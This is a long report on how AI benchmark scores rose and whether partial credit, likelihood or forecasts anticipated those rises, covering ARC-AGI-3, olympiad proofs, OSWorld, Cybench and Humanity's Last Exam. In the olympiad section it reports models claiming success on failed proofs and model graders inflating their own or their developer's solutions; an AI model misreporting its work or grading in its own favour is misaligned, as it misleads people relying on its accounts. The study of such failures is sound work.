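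The last two rows come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard scaffold, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. This change raised Astra's score by 37 points. The 62-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Astra in the minimal scaffold came mostly from better models, though developers may have trained those models on similar games in the meantime.

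ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which shows how test-time computation and memory interact:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled Astra's score in the standard scaffold, but made little difference when Astra could keep its reasoning. This is probably because a model that can't remember its reasoning has to redo it on every move, and higher effort helps it do that well enough. The best run with memory cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview's higher score had cost about 170 times as much as its lower one.

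At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so the penalty for extra actions mostly affects systems that search by trial and error. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

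The scaffold still matters for newer models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without, and that Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. The best offline competition entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on a separate set of hidden games. The version of that entry that led the competition in June used an open model with 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, which played by writing Python code. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the model played worse when Tufa Labs gave it hand-made tools.

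## Tests that recorded partial success: olympiad proofs, computer use, security exercises and expert questions

SWE-bench and FrontierMath count each item as solved or not solved. Four other tests recorded more detail while language models still scored poorly on them. Human graders gave olympiad proofs up to seven marks each. OSWorld, a test of computer use, can award a fraction of a point for a partly finished task. Cybench, a set of security exercises, breaks each exercise into smaller questions. Humanity's Last Exam records how confident models say they are in each answer. Scores on all four later became high, so each can be used to check whether the more detailed results signalled the rise earlier.

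### Olympiad proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a contest for secondary-school students who have qualified through easier ones. It has six problems, each requiring a full proof. One problem in 2025 concerned Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it. Contestants had to determine for which positive whole numbers $k$ the average of the $k$th powers of the numbers in a row is a whole number for every row. They had to find the answer, which is all even numbers, and prove it.

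For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing reasoning models within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. Two experienced olympiad mathematicians marked each solution out of seven, for a total of 42 marks across the exam, and gave partial credit for significant progress. No model in the first round of grading earned as much as 5% of the marks.

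Petrov and colleagues then added five more models, four of which did much better. Average marks per problem, calculated from their results, show where the two groups differed:

| Problem | Seven weaker models | Four stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 5.95 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The weaker models wrote 168 solutions, and only one, by Grok 3 on Problem 1, earned full marks. They would have scored 0.6% if only complete proofs had counted, and partial credit raised that to only 3.6%. The other 167 solutions averaged about a fifth of a mark each.

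The January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 earned 2.0 marks out of 42, and the May version earned 12.6. Both versions earned nearly all their marks on Problems 1 and 4, so January's partial marks could have been used to predict where the model would improve. But those were also the easiest problems, and an olympiad coach could have made the same prediction without seeing any marks. The weaker models earned almost as much on Problem 6 as on Problem 4, yet the stronger models hardly improved on Problem 6.

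The May version of R1 came out after the problems and their solutions were public, so it may have been trained on them. This is less of a concern for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before the problems were. It earned 10.3 marks, or 25%.

For each failed solution, the graders recorded the first serious mistake, which was most often faulty logic. Most models calculated well. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, and only o3 admitted failure, in two attempts at Problem 2. Models tended to try the same wrong approach in all four attempts, which suggests that a few more attempts would not have helped much.

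Some of the mistakes seemed to come from training. Developers often reward a model for putting the correct final answer in a box, without checking the argument behind it. On the problem above, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers meet the condition, then boxed only 2. Other models noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. These habits did little harm in contests that ask only for a number, where the leading models already matched top human competitors. Results in those contests were probably a better sign of later progress than the proof marks, because they showed that the models could already do much of the mathematics but lacked practice in writing proofs.

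Spending more did not close the gap. Running o1-pro on the whole test cost $228, and the model averaged 1.2 marks, while running the May version of R1 cost 91 cents.

Using models instead of human graders would have produced misleading scores. Given the marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini awarded its own proofs 19.5 marks, while the human graders gave them 0.9. It also gave the January version of R1 slightly more marks than the May version, although the human graders' marks for the May version were six times as high. The newer o4-mini came closer to the human marks, but it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

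In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which also has six problems worth seven marks each. The model earned 35 of the 42 marks (83%), with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. OpenAI reported the same result for an unreleased model.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's announcement and a separate paper, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*. In that paper, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had the public model write, check and correct proofs in a loop, and reported that it solved five problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned only a quarter of the USAMO marks that spring, so the loop probably accounts for much of the rise.

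### Computer use

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) consists of 369 tasks on an ordinary Ubuntu desktop, such as deleting one company's cookies from the browser or filling in a spreadsheet. After each task, a program written for that task inspects the computer and awards 1 for success or 0 for failure, though it can award a decimal in between for partial success. The agents could take at most 15 steps per task. Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes.

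The best agent, which used GPT-4 and read the accessibility tree (a text description of the screen), scored 12.24%. Agents that saw only screenshots, as a person would, scored at most 5.8%.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because 30 of the tasks are impossible and an agent gets full credit for saying so. An agent that declared every task impossible would score 8.1%, higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested.

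Partial credit barely affected the results. Xie and colleagues report scores for five groups of tasks, and GPT-4's are equivalent to completing 5, 4.2, 20, 13 and 3 tasks, or 45.2 in total. Partial credit therefore probably added about 0.2 of a task, or 0.05 percentage points. The same 0.2 recurs in the office scores of many other agents, which suggests that they all received the same partial credit on a single task.

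On the 101 tasks that involve several programs, one complete success is worth 0.99%. Six of the combinations scored above zero but below 0.99%, so all their credit was for partly completed tasks. A forecaster would have learned very little from this partial credit.

Scores depended partly on what the agents could see. GPT-4V scored 5.26% with screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also had the accessibility tree, which gives the position of each button and menu, so much of its difficulty was evidently in finding things on the screen. GPT-4o improved by a similar amount, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the tree. Xie and colleagues also saw agents click in the wrong place, repeat actions and get confused by unexpected windows. Sharper screenshots and a longer record of past steps helped, and in some cases doubled the score.

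| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4V, screenshots only | 5.3% |
| April 2024 | GPT-4, accessibility tree | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more steps | 22.0% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the later scores for their own systems, which worked from screenshots. GPT-5.4 passed the students' score of 72.36% less than two years after the first results. The last two scores come from OSWorld-Verified, which the benchmark's maintainers released in July 2025 with corrected tasks, so some of the gain may come from the corrections. Allowing more steps also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by half, without any change to the model.

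The early comparison of inputs correctly showed a weakness that developers could fix, but it did not show when they would fix it. It also suggested a much smaller gain than the one that followed, because no agent reached 13% even with the accessibility tree.

### Security exercises

Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has 40 exercises from "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams of security specialists look for a flaw in a practice system and use it to retrieve a secret piece of text. The first human team to solve each exercise took from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, depending on the exercise.

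Each model attempted the exercises in two ways. In the unguided runs, the agent received the exercise and had to find the secret text. In the guided runs, the agent answered a series of questions about intermediate steps, and the last question asked for the same secret text. This gives three scores: unguided success, guided success on the final question, and a subtask score, which is the share of all the questions answered correctly.

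The subtask score also gives a minimum for how much a model achieved on exercises it did not finish. If the guided success rate is $G$ and the subtask score is $S$, finished exercises contributed at most $G$ to $S$. The model must therefore have answered at least

$$\frac{S-G}{1-G}$$

of the questions on the others. The last column gives this minimum.

| Model | Unguided | Guided | Subtask score | Steps on unfinished exercises |
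|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% | 28% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 6% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% | 1% |

Subtask scores can distinguish models with the same headline score. Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview both solved four exercises unguided, but o1-preview answered more of the intermediate questions, including at least 41% of those on exercises it failed. It was a reasoning model, the type behind much of the later progress on other tests. Some of its lead may be due to a higher output limit, because Zhang and colleagues let it write up to 32,768 tokens per response and limited the other models to 2,000.

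An agent with a high subtask score might not have got that far alone. In one exercise, GPT-4o failed to say which file contained a flaw, but the next question named the file. GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly and found the secret text. An early mistake would normally ruin the whole attempt, but the agent got a fresh start at each question.

Guidance improved the final result for four models, worsened it for three and made no difference for o1-preview. Each model made one attempt at each of the 40 exercises, and the largest change was only three exercises, so chance could explain most of these differences.

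Human solving times were a clearer guide to difficulty. Without guidance, no model solved an exercise that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. With guidance, GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes. Given three attempts and a different scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11 exercises with guidance, including one that had taken people over two hours. With the same scaffold but no guidance, it solved eight, all of which had taken people 11 minutes or less. The guided results showed that models were close to solving some longer exercises without guidance, though times from different competitions are hard to compare.

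Scores on Cybench were also less likely to jump suddenly than scores on a test with items of similar difficulty. Zhang and colleagues chose exercises with solving times spread roughly evenly across about nine and a half doublings. A model's score therefore rises by about four exercises, or 10 percentage points, each time the length of exercise it can manage doubles.

Anthropic's later figures still rose quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.9% of the exercises in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% that September, both with ten attempts at each exercise. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved close to 100% with 30 attempts. Extra attempts are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 2024, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% with either one attempt or three in Zhang and colleagues' test.

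The subtask scores were a useful warning. In August 2024, the best models completed almost half of the intermediate steps but solved fewer than a fifth of the exercises. Within about a year, the share of exercises solved in full had passed those earlier subtask scores. These averages don't show whether the exercises that models had half finished were the next ones they solved. Anthropic's later figures count only complete solutions, so they don't show whether subtask scores kept rising before complete solutions did.

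### Expert questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, from ballet to quantum mechanics. The questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The grader gives credit only for the correct answer, not for working.

| Model, early 2025 | Accuracy | Calibration error |
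|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, text questions only | 13.4% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1, text questions only | 8.5% | 73% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |

The organisers had built the exam to produce low scores. They tried every proposed question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, and rejected any short-answer question that a model got right. They allowed a multiple-choice question if at most one model answered it correctly. Grok 2 was not used in the filtering and still scored only 3%, so the questions were probably hard for other models of the time too. But the filtering means the first scores understate how models would have done on expert questions in general.

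Guessing matters at this level. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. Someone who guessed on all of them and left the rest blank could score up to

$$0.24 \times \frac{1}{5} = 4.8\%,$$

more than four of the models in the table. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero say little about progress.

Scores by subject were an early sign that reasoning models would gain most in mathematics. On text questions, GPT-4o scored 2.3% in mathematics and 2.6% in the humanities, while o3-mini scored 18.6% and 5.2%. DeepSeek-R1, however, did slightly better in the humanities than in mathematics.

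Each model also rates its confidence in each exam answer from 0% to 100%. The calibration error measures the typical gap between that confidence and the model's accuracy, so when accuracy is close to zero, the error nearly equals the confidence. GPT-4o's error of 89% implies that it was typically about 90% sure of answers that were almost all wrong.

Calibration error could not have served as a warning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if it is always wrong, and the worst possible error if it is always right. The error also shrinks as an overconfident model's score rises, even if the model gets no better at judging its own answers. A model that always states 91% confidence has an error of 83 points when it gets 8% of the questions right, and 17 points when it gets 74% right. The likelihood a model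 assigns to the correct answer might have been more informative, because stated confidence concerns only the answer the model gave.

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would score above 50% on the exam by the end of 2025. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* reported that even Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, struggled to exceed 50%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The models in the first test had no tools, so the rise from 8% reflects both better models and an easier set-up. The exam's questions are also public, so models may have been trained on them.

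Disputed answers are the main difficulty in interpreting the later scores. Reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. After two audits, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions. For biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

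*HLE-Verified* (2026) found more problems. Its reviewers confirmed 668 of the questions, revised 1,143 and remained unsure about 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version than on the old one overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on the faulty questions that the reviewers had revised. Those two gains are consistent if roughly a quarter of the questions had errors that could affect a score. Many of the other revisions must have changed only the explanation, which the grader ignores.

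If a quarter of the questions had wrong answers or faulty wording, a model with no inside knowledge would be unlikely to score much above 75% on the original exam, and Claude Fable 5.2 would have been close to that limit. The same errors would have lowered o1's score by less than three points in early 2025, so, as on FrontierMath, they would have mattered more as scores rose.

The refined version, HLE-Diamond, removes some of these difficulties. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as 1,000 updated questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis allows one attempt per question and no tools, and it requires written answers, so models cannot guess from a list of options. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% under these conditions in October 2026. This score is not directly comparable with scores on the original set because the questions differ, but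 it suggests that tools and lucky guesses were not the main reason for the rise.

By then, tests of this kind were going out of use. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had argued in May that benchmarks of the usual design, with text-only questions that are easy to grade and take human experts a few hours, were obsolete.

### Which partial scores gave warning

| Test | Early headline score | Early finer measure | Later headline score |
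|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 0.6% complete proofs | 3.6% of marks | 83% of marks, July 2025 |
| OSWorld | 12.2% | Fractions added about 0.05 points | 75.0%, March 2026 |
| Cybench | 17.5% | 43.9% of subtasks | 76.5% with ten attempts, September 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% | Confidence of about 90%, mostly in wrong answers | 74.2% with tools, November 2026 |

The olympiad row compares the seven weaker models on the USAMO with the gold-medal systems at the IMO, a different and harder contest.

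Only Cybench had a finer-grained score well above its headline score, because it asks about each step separately and lets the agent carry on after a wrong answer. Olympiad marking and OSWorld also allow partial credit, but one mistake can remove nearly all of it. An olympiad proof that goes wrong at the start earns almost nothing, however good the later algebra is. OSWorld checks the computer only at the end, so an agent that performs nine steps correctly and fails the tenth will often score zero.

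That design requires someone to write questions for every exercise. The questions also contain hints, so the subtask score overestimates what an agent can do unaided.

Where partial credit was also near zero, it predicted later gains no better than the headline score did. The score of 3.6% of marks on the USAMO came four months before the gold-medal results. The models' strong results on numerical contests, and errors that looked like habits from training, were better clues to that rise than the marks were. On OSWorld, too, the most useful early result came from giving the same model more information about the screen.

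## Whether finer signals and forecasts anticipated the rises

Outsiders cannot train smaller versions of o3 or GPT-5, so researchers have mostly used open models to study whether early signs precede a rise. They train or collect models that differ mainly in size, give each the same test, and look for a measure that improves before the headline score does.

### Abrupt gains and the choice of metric

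Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, nobody can predict the ability simply by extrapolating from small models. Many of the examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers. Small versions of GPT-3 failed at three-digit addition, for instance, and the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could suddenly do it, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*

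Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the marking. They asked four models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers, then marked the same answers in two ways. Accuracy, which requires every digit to be right, rose abruptly with model size on long answers. Token edit distance counts how many tokens a marker would have to change, and it improved steadily. The arithmetic of the ten-step table, applied to a five-token answer, shows why:

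| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 65% | 12% | 1.75 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench. If abilities really appeared suddenly, the jumps should show up under any reasonable metric, but at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics produced any. Two strict metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the jumps that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand, though that figure would be stronger evidence if we also knew what share of all tasks use those two metrics. In a more direct test, they rescored Google's LaMDA models on the same multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

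Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepted that some tasks improve smoothly under metrics that give partial credit. But he argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He thought a smoother measure would be valuable if it could predict when models will start getting whole answers right, and he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. He also pointed out that when models transcribed words into the phonetic alphabet, the curve bent sharply even for loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct text. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt rise, or when.

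The two sides were partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that underlying performance can improve smoothly even when scores rise suddenly, while Wei asked whether anyone could have predicted that improvement.

Later studies found jumps that changing the metric does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found a threshold in answer likelihood on two tests, MMLU and C-Eval, and the Brier score also has a threshold on both. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found sudden changes at the same point in training in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes skills that some training runs acquire and others don't, depending on the random starting point, so the average over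 many runs looks gradual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, and leaves open which of the others reflect a real change in a model's internal workings.

### From likelihood to a score

Likelihood is the obvious candidate for an early signal because it usually improves steadily as developers use more computation in training. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified where this steady trend disappears on multiple-choice tests. They ran five families of open models on twelve tests and calculated how closely various measures tracked training computation on each question.

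On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a science test unrelated to ARC-AGI, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation on about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the listed options. The correlation weakened further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

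Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because the forecaster must also predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 1% to 3%, and that of a tempting wrong option from 0.5% to 4%. The probability of the correct option has tripled, but the model now gets the question wrong. Switching to the Brier score didn't solve this, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

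FrontierMath and SWE-bench are not multiple-choice, but the likelihood a model assigns to the reference answer is still hard to use as a measure. A software issue in SWE-bench can have many correct patches, so the probability that a model writes the maintainers' own patch differs from the probability that it fixes the issue.

No answer likelihoods have been published for the closed models in the case studies: Claude 2, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench; o1-preview, o3 and GPT-5 on FrontierMath; and GPT-4o, o1-preview, o3 and the Gemini models on ARC-AGI. People outside the companies therefore don't know whether likelihood rose before those scores did.

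### Measuring very small success rates

Testers can also measure low ability by letting a model try again until it succeeds. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) allowed up to about 100,000 attempts per item and usually stopped after one or two successes. If a model needs $K$ attempts to get $r$ successes, its estimated success rate is $r/K$. With so few successes, the estimate for a single item is rough, but averaging over many items makes it more precise.

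They trained models with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters. Some of the small models succeeded only about once in 100,000 attempts, which an ordinary test would record as zero. On several tasks the success rate rose with model size roughly as

$$P(N) \approx e^{-cN^{-\alpha}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. From the smaller models, Hu and colleagues predicted that the largest would have a success rate of 5.987% on HumanEval. The measured rate was 5.990%.

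That was their best prediction. On a task of identifying films from emoji, they predicted 0.31% and measured 0.26%, an error of 19%. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next one, and all the predicted rates were below 7%. The experiment shows that performance can follow an orderly trend even while the score is zero, but nobody used the trend to predict a jump to 50%.

On five of eight tasks built around unusual patterns, success grew faster than the formula predicts, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They proved that a task's having many steps cannot explain this. If success at each step follows the formula, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly holds it back. The length of a task can therefore explain why a score stays near zero, but not why it later rises faster than a fitted trend.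 Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may have several ways to solve a task, with a better one taking over as the model grows, though they tested this idea only loosely. If it is right, an early trend may reflect a method that larger models no longer use.

Cost limits the technique too. SWE-agent's successful runs cost $1.59 on average, so 100,000 attempts at that price would cost $159,000 per software issue. Testers of leading models have used far fewer attempts. For example, Epoch AI stopped at 132 per problem when it tested GPT-5 on FrontierMath.

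### Repeated sampling

A few hundred attempts at each problem are affordable with a cheap model. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024) ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, 250 times on each issue in SWE-bench Lite. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. At the time, the best published score for a single attempt was 43%.

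These figures fit the earlier SWE-agent experiment surprisingly well. Over SWE-agent's first six attempts, attempt $k$ added about $6.7/(k-1)$ points. Extending that pattern to 250 attempts gives 58%, and Brown and colleagues got 56% with a different model and scaffold.

Their paper came out in July 2024. In December, o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, the nearest comparable set. Repeated sampling with a weaker model had already shown that many more issues could be solved, but it underestimated how many.

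Brown and colleagues fitted the share of items solved at least once in $k$ attempts with

$$c \approx e^{ak^b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The fit was good for most models and tasks, but poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs. GPT-5's attempts at FrontierMath in 2025 levelled off instead of growing with the logarithm of $k$, at least partly because of faulty problems. A curve from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to another.

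### Fine-tuning as an early test

Fine-tuning is extra training on a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and in even weaker ones when there are more training examples. They used this to predict when models would acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

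They took partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, and fine-tuned them on different amounts of data. For each amount, they estimated the training loss $E$ at which scores begin to rise above chance. The estimates followed

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $D$ is the number of examples and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants. Reducing $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the predicted starting point for models without fine-tuning. On four older tests, the best-fit prediction came within 0.1 of the true loss, measured in natural-log units.

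In the best cases, the predictions used models trained with a quarter of the computation that the ability required. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the computation in large training runs has doubled about every nine months. At that rate, a factor of four would give roughly 18 months' notice.

The method predicts when scores start to rise, but not how high they will go. It also assumes that progress comes from lower loss in the main stage of training, whereas o1 and o3 owed much of their improvement to later training and longer reasoning. Only someone who can fine-tune the model can use the method.

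SWE-bench included a crude version of this test from the start. SWE-Llama 13b, a model fine-tuned to write patches, scored 0.7% five months before Devin scored 14%. One fine-tuned model is not a proper trial of the method, but fine-tuning inside a poor scaffold could not have shown how much a better scaffold would help.

### Forecasting within one training run

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, set a stricter standard, under which a forecaster must predict in advance when an ability will appear, give a range, and count the false alarms. The ability studied was induction, which lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. For example, if the text contains "A B" and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B". Induction relies on a simpler component, called a previous-token head, that passes along information about the preceding token.

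Howe trained 30 small models of the same design from different random starting points. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A simpler component formed a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the run, and runs in which it formed early also acquired induction early, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but only 50 steps ahead. The models' copying also improved slightly before the jump, but that improvement did not predict when the jump would come.

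Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to 20 new runs, half with a wider model and half with a new artificial language. In 19 of them, the ability appeared within the predicted range. A fixed lead of 975 steps would have failed under other changes, since halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability. Across 80 runs, however, the warning came about 84% of the way from the start of training to the ability's appearance, and a rule based on that proportion was right in all five runs of a further test.

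This would be hard to do for a leading model. Researchers knew in advance which component induction depends on, but nobody has identified the equivalent component for repairing software or solving research problems in mathematics. Companies also train each large model only once, so they have no set of similar runs to use for calibrating a warning.

### Dated forecasts and what happened

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for three tests of AI agents. They extrapolated the leading models' Elo ratings, which come from a website where users compare pairs of answers. These ratings had risen almost linearly with release date. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert each rating into a benchmark score. One set of forecasts assumed a simple scaffold, and another used the best published results.

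| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026, simple scaffold | 54% | 59.9% for GPT-5 Mini, a small model |
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026, best results | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, January 2026, best results | 66% | 76.5% by September 2025, with ten attempts |
| Cybench reaches 90%, best results | December 2026 | Close to 100% by February 2026, with 30 attempts |
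| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 25% | 25.2% in December 2024; 38% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, first half of 2026 | 70% | 50% on the original problems, 87% on the corrected ones |

The 87% forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high because Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a perfect system could score 100%, not because models improved too slowly. OpenAI's later review of flawed items suggests a limit nearer 84%. Even so, the forecast was only slightly better than assuming no change. It missed the eventual result by six points, while o3's existing score of 71.7% was nine points below that result.

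The Cybench forecast was more useful, although it underestimated progress. It missed by about 10 points, while a forecast of no change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's February 2025 score of 35.9% with ten attempts would have missed by about 40. The forecast's 95% range for reaching 90% ran from April 2026 to April 2029, and the near-perfect score came two months before that range began. Anthropic's repeated attempts somewhat inflate its scores, but the forecasters had also warned that their method left out gains from extra computation per answer.

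Pimpale and colleagues also forecast a score of 0.73 by January 2026 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research where a score of 1 matches human experts. Their best guess for reaching 1 was December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. The range reflects the uncertainty, but at nearly eight years it is too wide to help much in planning safeguards.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of FrontierMath's creators, had a median forecast of a 25% score on the benchmark by the end of 2025. OpenAI's expensive o3 demonstration reached that score a year early. But the first generally available model to reach it in Epoch AI's own tests was GPT-5, released in August 2025, only a few months ahead of the forecast. The size of the forecast's error therefore depends largely on how much computation a fair attempt is allowed to use.

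Epoch AI projected that scores on FrontierMath would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. They did, but only on the corrected problems released that June. Errors in the original problems probably made 70% unattainable on that version. Epoch AI had considered the projection plausible because models had already collectively solved 57% of the problems, but that figure came from the original version and could not be used to detect its errors.

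Not every forecast underestimated how quickly scores would rise. "Humanity's Last Exam" described it as plausible that models would exceed 50% on its benchmark by the end of 2025, but leading models were still struggling to pass that score in early 2026.

Most of these forecasts came after the initial rise from near zero, which is the difficult part to predict. When Pimpale and colleagues published, SWE-bench Verified scores were already above 70% and Cybench scores were well above zero. Only Besiroglu forecast from a near-zero score.

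Forecasts from an S-shaped curve are especially unreliable when scores are near zero. On a 100-item test, the difference between solving one item and solving three could easily be luck. On the logistic curve that Pimpale and colleagues fitted, moving from 1% to 3% takes as much progress as moving from 50% to 75%. Two lucky items can therefore shift a mid-range forecast by 25 points.

### Combining benchmarks into an index

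A capability index uses results from many benchmarks to place all models on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They apply a formula like that of item response theory to whole benchmarks, so that a model's score is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ sets how quickly scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4o comes out at 1.77 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67.

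On FrontierMath, for example, Epoch AI measured 11% for o3-mini, which has a capability of 2.29 at its high setting, and 27% for GPT-5 at high effort. These scores imply a slope of about 3.0 and a difficulty of about 2.98. If capability grew by 0.55 units a year, the best models would reach 50% about seven months after GPT-5, in March 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro did reach 50% in early 2026, so the forecast would have been a good one, but two data points can't support much confidence, and the faulty problems lowered all the scores.

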